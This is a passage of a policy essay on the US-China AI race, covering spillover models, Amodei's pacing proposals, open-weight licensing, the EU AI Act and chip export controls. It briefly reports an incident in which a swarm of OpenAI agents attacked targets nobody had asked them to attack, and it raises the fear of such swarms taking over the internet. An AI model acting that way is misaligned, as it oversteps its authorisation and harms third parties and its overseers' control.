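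A simple model shows what spillovers do to the follower's pace. Let g be the leader's speed and e the speed the follower could manage through its own effort. The number k measures how readily the follower learns from the leader. The wider the gap, the more there is to learn:

follower's speed = e + k × gap

The gap stops changing when both move at the same speed, that is, when e + k × gap = g. Rearranged, this gives:

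settled gap = (g − e) / k

The cases below are invented, and speed in them is in points a year on an imaginary scale of capability. The lag is the gap divided by the leader's speed.

| Case | g | e | k | Settled gap | Lag | Follower's settled speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast leader | 12 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 months | 12 |
| Leader halves its speed | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 months | 6 |
| Fast leader, less spillover | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 8 months | 12 |
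| Slower leader, less spillover, weaker follower | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 8 months | 6 |

When the leader halves its speed, the follower's speed eventually halves too, even though its own effort has not changed, but the leader's lead shrinks from 4 points to 1. Just after the leader slows, the follower still moves at 12, because it can still learn from the 4 points of progress that separate it from the leader. Its speed drops to about 8 after six months and about 7 after a year. This delay could cause political trouble, because for much of the first year the public would see the rival catching up fast and might well conclude that the policy had failed.

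If spillover (k) drops from 2 to 1 while the leader keeps moving at 12, the follower slows to 8 at first. The gap then widens, giving the follower more to learn from, until it moves at 12 again. Blocking distillation would therefore give the leader a longer lead but slow the follower only for a while. A leader that slowed down could keep its 4-point gap if it also reduced both spillover and the follower's own effort, as in the last row.

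The follower overtakes if e is greater than g. Suppose the leader in the first row cuts its speed to 3, below the follower's 4. The follower draws level after about 13 months and then goes ahead. If the leader stops completely, the follower draws level in less than seven months. A moderate slowdown can thus leave the leader in front when a halt would not.

ChinaTalk uses estimates for the real race to argue that the United States could slow down and probably stay ahead. It estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work, roughly twice the present lag. The essay *America First* also argues that Chinese developers who depend on American models for their progress would not necessarily take the lead if those models improved more slowly.

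The effect would depend on the kind of slowdown. If American developers accepted limits on compute, their lead would shrink, but perhaps by less than people expect, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese developers, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling counts equally, halving American compute would shorten the lead by about three months. If American developers instead kept finished models private for longer, their own pace would stay the same, but Chinese developers would have less to learn from, and the true gap might even widen.

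The biggest weakness in this reasoning is that e may rise. The race models predict that a follower tries harder as the gap closes. If a gap of 1 encouraged Beijing and Chinese investors to raise e from 4 to 7, the follower would pass a leader moving at 6. The follower's own effort may also grow as its models become good enough to help with AI research, which would make the follower less dependent on the leader.

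### What a race does to safety

Speed affects how careful developers are as well as who wins. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models a race in which each team has a certain level of skill and decides how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest team wins, and the less it gave up for safety, the greater the chance of a disaster that harms everyone. When the teams are bitter rivals and the leader knows exactly how far ahead it is, it gives up only as much speed as its lead allows, so it becomes less careful as the others get closer. The danger also grows with the teams' hostility to one another, and it can grow when they know more about each other's abilities.

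A large lead may not make the race safe either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe considered rivals who can trade safety for performance, so a state that is behind can gain ground by taking more risk. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Trager questioned the finding about information and found that knowing more about a rival can also reduce the danger. All these results come from mathematical models, not measurements of real developers, and they depend on the models' assumptions.

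Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe three risks a state takes by racing. It could lose the race, or the race could lead to war, since each side may fear that the balance of power is about to shift against it. Earlier arms races carried both of these risks. The new risk is that people could lose control of the AI itself, which would harm the winner along with everyone else. Rendall et al. also argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so an American sprint might provoke it into racing.

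### The case for slowing first

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents, in an incident involving Hugging Face, had carried out cyber-attacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He proposed first giving outside evaluators the same access as employees at each leading developer, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what others did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states.

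He attached conditions about China. In a passage that Qian quotes, he wrote that democracies could slow down by no more than their lead, or Chinese projects would pull ahead. He argued that they should therefore make the lead as large as possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backed tighter restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures against distillation and model theft.

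Amodei argues that the United States could use its lead to slow down even if China did not slow in response. But he also wrote that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and the American lead seems to be closer to half a year. By his own rule, the United States could gain the extra year or two only if its lead grew or China slowed too. The spillover argument makes his plan more plausible, because if China depended on American progress, it would catch up more slowly than he assumes.

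In November Amodei published a second essay with more specific proposals. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He said Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. He still rejected a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. If China kept its present speed, a 90-day wait would use up about half of a six-month lead, and a second wait for the next model would use up the rest.

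In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the United States was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and had other ways to restrain China, but he thought Anthropic's own standards of caution were far too low. Democratic congressman Greg Casar wanted a law banning AI too powerful for people to control.

Qian objects that no lead may ever feel large enough. In Washington, several people told her that stricter restrictions would give the United States a bigger lead and make it more comfortable with slowing down. When she asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the fear comes less from benchmark results than from a vague sense that China has hidden advantages. If she is right, Amodei's condition could put off a slowdown indefinitely. It could even encourage the self-improving AI he worries about, since that is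 one way to increase the lead.

In 2025, Alexander made a more modest case for caution. He estimated that the tests required by the main American safety bills would cost about $25 million for a model that cost $25 billion or more to train. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would bring the total to about 1% of training costs, and he allowed another 1% for future rules such as outside audits. He reasoned that if the United States can train a model 10 times as large as China's best, it could still train one 9.8 times as large under these rules. Some of the rules might even help it stay ahead, because secure data centres are harder for Chinese spies to get into. This is a good answer to people who say any safety law will give China the lead, but it is of little help in judging a slowdown that sets American developers back by months.

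Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argued against giving up safety rules to get ahead. He noted that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country that abandoned its rules would gain only a brief advantage. The percentages are a weak guide to how long a lead lasts, since two models released six months apart can have similar test scores. Short leads also make Amodei's plan harder, because they leave less time to spend on safety. Abiri's argument is most useful against the belief that one burst of speed would put the United States permanently ahead.

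American politicians mostly rejected a slowdown. According to Chen, Trump said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium, according to Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026).

### Inviting the rival to follow

Another reason to slow down first is that the rival might choose to do the same. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood described a method for encouraging this, which he called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. A state announces a small concession, invites its rival to reciprocate, and carries out the concession on schedule whether or not the rival does. Each step must be easy for the rival to see and small enough to leave the state secure. If the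 rival reciprocates, the next step can be larger. If the rival takes advantage of the concession, the state resists firmly and then tries again.

President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. The Soviet press printed his speech, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests that August. But a one-sided step can also fail. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

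The most successful example came in 1991. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Both countries withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty. But conditions were unusually good. The Soviet Union was falling apart after a failed coup, so both governments wanted its weapons secured, and with the Warsaw Pact gone, many of those weapons had lost their purpose. The United States also kept its long-range missiles. Without inspections, it could not be sure Moscow had done everything it promised, and American officials later said Russia had not.

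This method is harder to use with AI. Satellites could detect some signs of a withdrawal of weapons, but Beijing has little way of knowing whether Anthropic delayed its training by six weeks. Since Anthropic is a private company, its restraint also does not commit Washington to anything.

Beijing's public response was hostile. The commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Stan points out that the ministry treated one executive's blog post as American policy. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China to cooperate while asking for restrictions to slow it down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with China's open models. The state newspaper China Daily said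 the companies behind the call for a slowdown wanted to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

Xiang's complaint is fair. Osgood advised states to make concessions that a suspicious rival could recognise as concessions, and Amodei's came with a request to take chips away from that rival. The claim that the safety concerns are only a cover is less convincing, since Anthropic has accepted delays and outside evaluators that its Chinese competitors do not face. Each side also doubts that the other would slow down. Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China refused to. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst quoted by Sputnik, predicted that no American company would really slow down, because each wanted the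 others to slow down while it kept going.

State media's public statements may not be Beijing's whole position. The criticism appeared as the two governments were preparing for AI safety talks and a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. China Daily itself called for cooperation on risks that neither country could manage alone, and Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese regulators have acknowledged AI could go beyond human control.

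Beijing has also delayed its own developers when it was worried about what their models might do. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says Chinese companies delayed releases for three to six months in 2023 while officials wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals. Those rules were mainly about political content, and they delayed releases rather than research. Sheehan thinks Chinese regulators could use the same system if they came to see AI-enabled cyber-attacks as a similar threat. An American slowdown would probably be more likely to draw a Chinese response if it addressed a danger Beijing already feared.

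## How customers and market-entry rules change what a developer releases

Customers and foreign regulators have some influence over whether a developer publishes a model's weights, what its licence allows and how much it tests the model before release, but they seldom decide how fast it builds the next one. Chinese developers also exert commercial pressure by offering cheap models to American developers' customers.

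### Why a follower gives its weights away

A developer that publishes its weights lets others run an expensive model without paying for it. The market leader has little reason to do this, since customers already come to it. A follower first has to get noticed, and programmers will try a free model from a company they have never heard of. Stanford HAI reports that researchers at Chinese developers see open releases as a way to earn credibility with peers abroad.

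Customers may also trust a model more if they can run it themselves. A German bank that uses a Chinese company's online service sends its data to that company, but if it downloads the model's weights, it can keep the data on its own servers. But James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that outsiders may not know what is in such a model or whether it will "phone home" with their data. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* mentions Qwen models that contacted Alibaba's servers without permission, though follow-up research suggested this was probably an accident.

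Releasing open weights also lets a developer's model run on other companies' compute. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because it did not have enough chips to meet demand. It published the weights ten days after the launch. Chan told Scientific American that an open release uses computing capacity that other companies have already built, and that American chip restrictions are one reason, though not the only one, that Chinese developers find this attractive.

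A hypothetical example shows why a shortage of chips favours open weights. Suppose customers want 300 units of a model's work. The developer earns 10 on each unit it serves itself and a fee of 1 on each unit that another company serves using the published weights. If the developer publishes the weights when it has enough chips to serve everyone, other hosts take a third of its customers.

| Developer's own capacity | Profit with closed weights | Profit with open weights |
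|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 300 units | 3,000 | 2,100 |

A developer that can serve only 100 units sells all its capacity whether or not it releases its weights, so the fees are extra income. Once it can serve everyone, it loses a sale each time a customer goes to another host. Chip restrictions may therefore encourage Chinese developers to release their weights, even when the government imposing the restrictions wants those weights kept private.

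Investors push developers towards closed weights. AI Proem's newsletter *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine* is based on conversations with investors and people at Chinese developers in the spring of 2026. It describes companies that raised their prices and favoured customers willing to sign long contracts. One insider compared this to giving up erguotou, a cheap spirit, to sell Moutai, a luxury brand. Lin Junyang, who led the Qwen team and believed in open release, left Alibaba after a disagreement with its chief executive, who wanted to make more money from AI.

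The same newsletter explains why the whole industry is unlikely to stop publishing model weights. If every leading developer kept its weights private, all could charge more. But any one of them can win users by publishing a good model, which makes it hard for the others to charge much for something similar. AI Proem says that two companies would both keep their weights private, but that a third would change that. The number probably matters less than whether at least one company gains more from attention than from fees. DeepSeek seems to be such a company, as its founder has told investors that its models will stay open.

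### The releases of 2026

In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* argued that Chinese developers were abandoning open weights because they needed revenue to pay for chips. Alibaba had just launched Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as hosted services, and Z.ai was doing the same with GLM-5-Turbo. The essay predicted that open releases would continue mainly from companies whose models were slightly behind the best in China.

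Alibaba's record fits this argument fairly well. It had kept the weights of its top line, Max, private since the line began in January 2025. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, released later in April, was also available only through Alibaba's own services, while smaller Qwen3.6 models were open, according to The AI Track's *Alibaba Releases Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, Its Most Powerful AI Model Yet*. The one exception, Qwen3.8-Max, was only partly open. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* explains that the version Alibaba published in August handled only text and could not take in documents as long as the paid version could.

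When Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed in November, it promised open weights for smaller Qwen4 models, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*. Only one earlier Max model was open, so the closed release looks more like a return to Alibaba's usual practice than a new retreat from openness, although *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts it with "earlier Qwen flagships".

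MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, kept publishing weights but restricted their commercial use. Its M2 model had allowed commercial use. The licence for M2.7, which ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026* (2026) reproduces, lets people use the model freely for non-commercial purposes but requires written permission for commercial use. In June MiniMax promised to publish the weights of its next model, M3, within ten days, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax M3 debuts eclipsing GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro*. Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips* reports that the company plans to do the same with its newest flagship, M4.

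Moonshot found a way to earn more from its best models while still publishing them. A reader who replied to the ChinaTalk essay pointed out that the company released Kimi K2.6 under a permissive licence and raised the price of its own service by 58% in the same week. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a new clause in the Kimi K3 licence that requires any company that sells access to AI models and earns more than $20 million a year to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The clause lets Moonshot charge large hosts for weights that small users get free. Seven companies were soon offering K3 on OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

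Chinese developers were favouring open weights again by August. Lv (2026) reported in *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* that DeepSeek released the final version of its open V4 Pro on the same day that Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max. In the autumn, Moonshot released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026).

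ChinaTalk was right that Chinese developers needed more revenue, but several found ways to get it without closing their best models. Open releases also included some of China's leading models. When Qwen3.8-Max was released, an AI performance index from the research firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 just above it and both slightly above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

The bigger change was in the licences. Stanford HAI found in December 2025 that Chinese developers were moving towards more permissive terms. In 2026 Moonshot and MiniMax tightened theirs, and Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max required companies to seek a separate licence if they had more than $50 million in annual revenue from model hosting or coding assistants built on the model. Stricter terms give developers more income, but they do little for a government worried about misuse, because a criminal can download the weights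 and ignore the licence.

### The pressure on American developers

In July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. OpenRouter measures use in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. China AI Dispatch's *The Silicon Curtain* reports that 45% of the tokens American companies bought through OpenRouter on 7 July went to Chinese models.

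These figures exaggerate the threat to American revenue. OpenRouter is one marketplace, and it attracts programmers who like to switch between models and compare prices. Its data leave out large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Token prices also differ greatly. If every Chinese token cost a seventh of an American one, Chinese models with 45% of the tokens would account for only about 10% of the revenue.

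Download counts are also an imperfect measure of use. Lv cites a Hugging Face report in which Chinese models had 41% of downloads worldwide and had overtaken American ones for the first time. Stanford HAI had already put China slightly ahead in the year to August 2025, with 17.1% against 15.8%, so the figures depend heavily on who counts and how. The counts also leave out closed models, which customers cannot download and which make up most of what American developers sell. Someone may also download a model and never use it, or download it once and serve thousands of people.

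Chinese models are not always cheaper than American ones. Lv says DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a seventh as much as Grok 4.6, a closed American model of similar quality. But Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written for K3, the same as Anthropic charged for its mid-range Claude Sonnet 4.6. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Qwen3.8-Max cost $1.13 per task and K3 cost $0.86, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, which scored almost as well, cost $0.40.

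Open models still put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, especially for routine work. An investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' requests and leave the hardest 5% to OpenAI or Anthropic. That would hurt both companies, whose stock-market valuations depend on customers paying a premium, but it would not necessarily slow them down. If only the hardest tasks still paid well, American developers would have a strong reason to keep improving their best models.

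Chinese competition has changed what at least one American developer releases. After DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. That August, OpenAI released two open-weight language models, its first since 2019, but kept its most capable models closed. Altman told CNBC that one factor in the release was that the world would otherwise have built mostly on Chinese open models.

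Meta may be another case. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model, and said it would publish the weights of the more capable Muse Spark 1.2. In an open letter that Lv describes, Mark Zuckerberg complained that US restrictions on data and training put American developers at a disadvantage to foreign ones, and said that banning foreign open models would not solve the problem. But Meta had published its Llama models for years before DeepSeek became famous, so Chinese competition cannot be the whole explanation.

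### What a foreign regulator can demand

A large market's rules can influence developers far beyond its borders. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect because the European Union has done it so often. A company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, and it may follow them everywhere if making separate versions is expensive. Bradford says the rules also spread when other governments copy European law.

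Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the idea to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). A developer facing a new European rule can comply worldwide, make a separate version for Europe or leave the market. Its choice depends on how much it earns in Europe, what compliance costs and how hard it is to maintain two versions. A developer can easily confine a rule about labelling the finished product to Europe, but a rule about training data or testing affects the model from an early stage, and few companies would train an expensive model twice. Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that parts of the EU's law would spread, and they expected the strongest effect on large American technology companies.

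The EU AI Act now covers general-purpose models, including those from companies outside Europe. Their developers must write technical documentation, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began in August 2025. A year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

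The law presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of training compute is:

calculations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. DeepSeek reports that its V3 model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. V3, the model behind the company's rise to fame, would therefore have escaped the strictest duties unless the Commission had singled it out. Qwen3.8-Max has 95 billion active parameters and would reach the threshold after training on about 17.5 trillion tokens. Alibaba has not said how many it used, but it trained the earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion, so Qwen3.8-Max probably exceeds the threshold.

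Open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork, but not from the duties that come with systemic risk. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence does not count as open-source if large users need separate permission. Moonshot's licence for K3 and Alibaba's for Qwen3.8-Max would probably fail that test.

Some developers have excluded the European market from their licences. The Chinese company MiniMax published the weights of H3, a model that makes videos, under a licence that excludes the EU, Britain, South Korea and the United States. In *Any License Question Ask here!*, MiniMax attributes the American exclusion to a copyright dispute with Hollywood studios and the others to unsettled rules on AI-made video. Tencent, also Chinese, had already excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea from licences for its Hunyuan models. Meta, an American company, withheld its open Llama 4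 models from companies based in the EU.

MiniMax still sells access to H3 everywhere through its own service, because it can block misuse and apply local rules there. It said people in the excluded places could apply for a licence if they promised suitable safeguards. One user asked how the company would check those promises and said only businesses afraid of legal trouble would obey the restriction. A reply that appears to come from a MiniMax employee told another user that applicants would get access automatically. If so, the exclusion does more to limit the company's liability than to prevent harm from the model.

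### Certifying a country before buying its AI

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a stronger version of market pressure in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Governments would agree on minimum safety standards for civilian AI, write them into national law and supervise their own developers. A new international organisation would then check whether each country's laws met the standards and whether its regulators enforced them. It would certify the country rather than each company or model, so developers would not have to reveal their secrets to foreign inspectors.

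Certified countries would ban imports of AI from uncertified countries, and of goods whose supply chains involve that AI. They could also refuse to export chips and other specialised inputs to uncertified countries. The organisation could make these bans a condition of certification. Each new member would then close another market to uncertified countries, making it more attractive for them to join.

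Aviation has a similar system. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other governments supervise their airlines to international standards. If a government fails the assessment, none of its airlines, even safe ones, can start new services to the United States until it improves. Airlines therefore have a reason to press their governments for better regulation, and Trager and colleagues hope AI developers would do the same.

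The size of the first group can determine whether every other country wants to join or none does. Suppose a country loses 3 by meeting the standards and 1 for each member's market it can't enter. If the group has two members, the country loses only 2 by staying out, so it should not join. If the group has four members, it loses 4 by staying out, so it should join.

The best precedent is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members had to ban imports of these chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later had to stop exporting the chemicals to those countries. They also banned imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty could keep trading if the members agreed that it already met the requirements, which is close to certification. The treaty took effect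 only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so the first group was large enough to matter.

The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these trade rules were central to the treaty's success, because they gave countries a reason to join and took away the advantage of staying out. Every country had joined by 2009. But the treaty also gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its members created a fund to pay those countries' costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the fund was created, so the trade rules cannot fully explain the treaty's success.

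The treaty also shows which AI import bans would be hard to enforce. Its members considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A ban on goods whose production involved uncertified AI would be harder still, since a car or a shirt carries no trace of the model that planned the factory's shifts. China exports well over $3 trillion of goods a year, so such a ban would be a powerful threat, but few importing countries could afford to carry it out. A ban on Chinese AI services alone would be much easier to enforce but would cost China little, because its developers earn little abroad.

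Neither country has much AI revenue to lose in the other's home market. China requires public chatbots to get official approval, and OpenAI does not offer its services there. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic estimated it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off Chinese users. That is small compared with its revenue elsewhere. Certification would therefore depend on the markets where both countries compete, such as Europe, India and the Gulf. American developers would need certification too, and they have more foreign revenue at stake than Chinese developers do.

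### Published weights and foreign customers

Open weights weaken all these rules because nobody has to import the model. Once it is online, people can copy it across borders without the developer's help. The developer may earn nothing from those copies, so a government ban on them may not reduce its revenue. Users can also remove safeguards that the developer added to satisfy a regulator. A programmer who had made an uncensored version of another company's video model asked on MiniMax's discussion page whether he could do the same with H3.

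CFCs were easier to police than copied models, which leave no comparable physical trace. When emissions of one CFC rose unexpectedly after 2012, scientists used air samples to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell. Governments could still stop banks, hospitals and cloud companies from using uncertified models, because these organizations are easy to find, have legal staff and want to avoid fines. That would reduce the developer's influence and some of its income from hosts, but it would not stop a criminal or a foreign intelligence service from using a copy.

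Rules work better on services that the developer runs itself. In February 2025 DeepSeek suspended downloads of its app in South Korea after the privacy regulator raised concerns about how the company handled personal data. The app returned in April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy and let users opt out of having their data used for training. DeepSeek's published weights stayed available throughout. The market-entry rule changed how a Chinese developer treated its foreign users, but the rule had nothing to do with testing for dangerous capabilities.

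Chinese developers have recently become more careful about those capabilities too. *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards* (Singh, 2026) reports that Alibaba removed material on cyber-attacks from Qwen4-Max's training data, kept material useful for defence, and added safeguards to keep the model from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Tencent limited the cyber training of its Hy4 model to defence, and Moonshot said it had deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyber-attacks, according to Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*. The same article cites an October SemiAnalysis report that found leading Chinese developers had published safety results for only about 31 of 857 models (3.6%).

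Foreign customers may have encouraged this, since a bank is unlikely to buy a model known for helping hackers. But none of the three companies has publicly given that as its reason, and Chinese regulators and customers worry about cyber-attacks too. Alibaba's finding that Qwen4-Max gives users little extra help with dangerous tasks comes from its own tests. Removing dangerous data may also achieve less than it seems. Colville reports that Moonshot's model still scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cyber benchmark, perhaps because a model very good at programming can work out much of what was removed.

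## The case for export restrictions

A developer that dislikes a foreign market's rules can stay out of that market, but it cannot train a large model without chips. If the leader's government can use export restrictions to keep good chips from the rival, it can slow the rival's developers without having to persuade them or their government.

### Why chips are the target

Chris Miller, a historian at Tufts University, explains in *Chip War* (2022) that while many countries sell oil, advanced chips depend on a handful of companies, and some production steps depend on just one. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the best AI processors, using ASML's machines. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. American law reaches the foreign companies among these through the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign chips made with American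 software or tools, as practically all advanced chips are.

Chips are much easier to withhold than the other things a developer needs. Researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs, and anyone can copy a dataset. Chips have to come from a factory, and a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips weighs about 130 kg. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of such chips. Officials can count them as they leave the factory, although they have found it much harder to track them afterwards.

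The first American restrictions had a military purpose, but they covered all of China's AI industry. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Washington research centre CSIS, attributes this to military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of trying to make the best commercial AI available to its armed forces. Because of this policy, American officials could not cut off the Chinese military without also restricting Chinese companies.

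Shortly before those restrictions appeared, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies, but he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in the most foundational ones, including advanced chips. Lutnick's later plan to stay one step ahead of what China could build was closer to the older policy.

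David Feith, who served on the National Security Council early in Trump's second term, was among about 20 security specialists who signed a letter against H20 sales in July 2025. They argued that the H20 was far from obsolete because it runs finished models very well, and that the Chinese military would benefit from it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that takes a hard line on China, has also opposed chip sales. Anthropic's paper on what the AI contest might look like in 2028 treats the restrictions as central to keeping the American lead. Anthropic would gain commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, but Feith and the foundation have no such interest and reach much the same conclusion.

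Export restrictions appeal to all of them because the policy does not require Beijing's agreement, inspections of Chinese data centres or trust in Chinese promises. Washington has to control its own companies and win over a few friendly governments.

### How a shortage slows a developer

Developers use chips to try out ideas, train models and answer customers' questions, and a shortage forces them to choose between these. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips for research and each experiment needs 500 for a week. It can run 20 experiments a week, and if one idea in 20 works, it finds about one improvement a week. With 2,500 chips, it can run only five experiments a week and finds an improvement about once a month.

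A shortage also limits the size of the models a developer can train. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, an Nvidia chip for the Chinese market that calculates as fast as the H100. That is about eight weeks on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used. With 750 chips, the same job would take about five months, and a job ten times as large would take more than four years, by which time the model would be badly out of date.

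Finally, a developer with too few chips has to turn customers away, as Moonshot did when it stopped taking subscriptions for Kimi K3. The developer then loses income that could have paid for more chips.

A ban on only the newest chips would leave a rival with much of what it needs, because older chips remain useful. Nvidia has replaced its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, with Blackwell. But the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 still used mainly Hopper chips. It also noted that developers had kept earlier generations in use for frontier training for roughly four years.

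The Institute for Progress also studied a proposal to sell China the B30A, a scaled-down Blackwell chip that was still more than 12 times as powerful as the H20. The institute estimated that Chinese developers could use the B30A to build supercomputers as powerful as American ones at a similar cost. If chip factories were at full capacity, each chip sold to China would leave one fewer for everyone else. A restriction would then speed up the leader as well as slow the follower.

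Capability probably falls by less than the supply of chips. A developer whose supply falls by half will first drop its least promising experiments and least profitable customers, and it will work harder to make its software efficient. The research example above also assumes that a developer cannot tell good ideas from bad ones in advance, but experienced researchers often can.

### Chips and the machines that make them

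According to CSIS's analysis, the first rules were an attempt to cut China off from AI chips, the software for designing them, the machines for making them, and the parts Chinese companies would need to build such machines themselves.

A ban on chips takes effect quickly because a growing AI industry needs new chips every few months. A ban on chipmaking machines takes years to have an effect, because the machines already in Chinese factories keep working and a new factory takes two or three years to build and longer to run well. In the invented example below, the rival makes 100 units of chips a year and imports 300. Its factories would double their output by year 3 if they could keep buying foreign machines, but would stay at 100 without them.

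| Restriction | Rival's new chips in year 1 | Rival's new chips in year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 500 |
| Machines only | 400 | 400 |
| Chips only | 100 | 200 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

The ban on chipmaking machines makes no difference in year 1, but by year 3 it determines how far the rival can replace the chips it no longer imports. If a government restricts only chips, the rival has a reason to expand its factories and can still buy the machines it needs to do so.

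Real factories keep improving. In September 2023 Huawei launched a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese company SMIC. The American rules were meant to hold Chinese factories at 14 or 16 nanometres (a smaller number means finer circuits and a better chip). But being able to make some good chips does not guarantee a large supply. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei aimed to make 400,000 of its Ascend 910 AI chips in 2025. Many had defects, and Huawei had to divide them among several developers, which made large training runs difficult.

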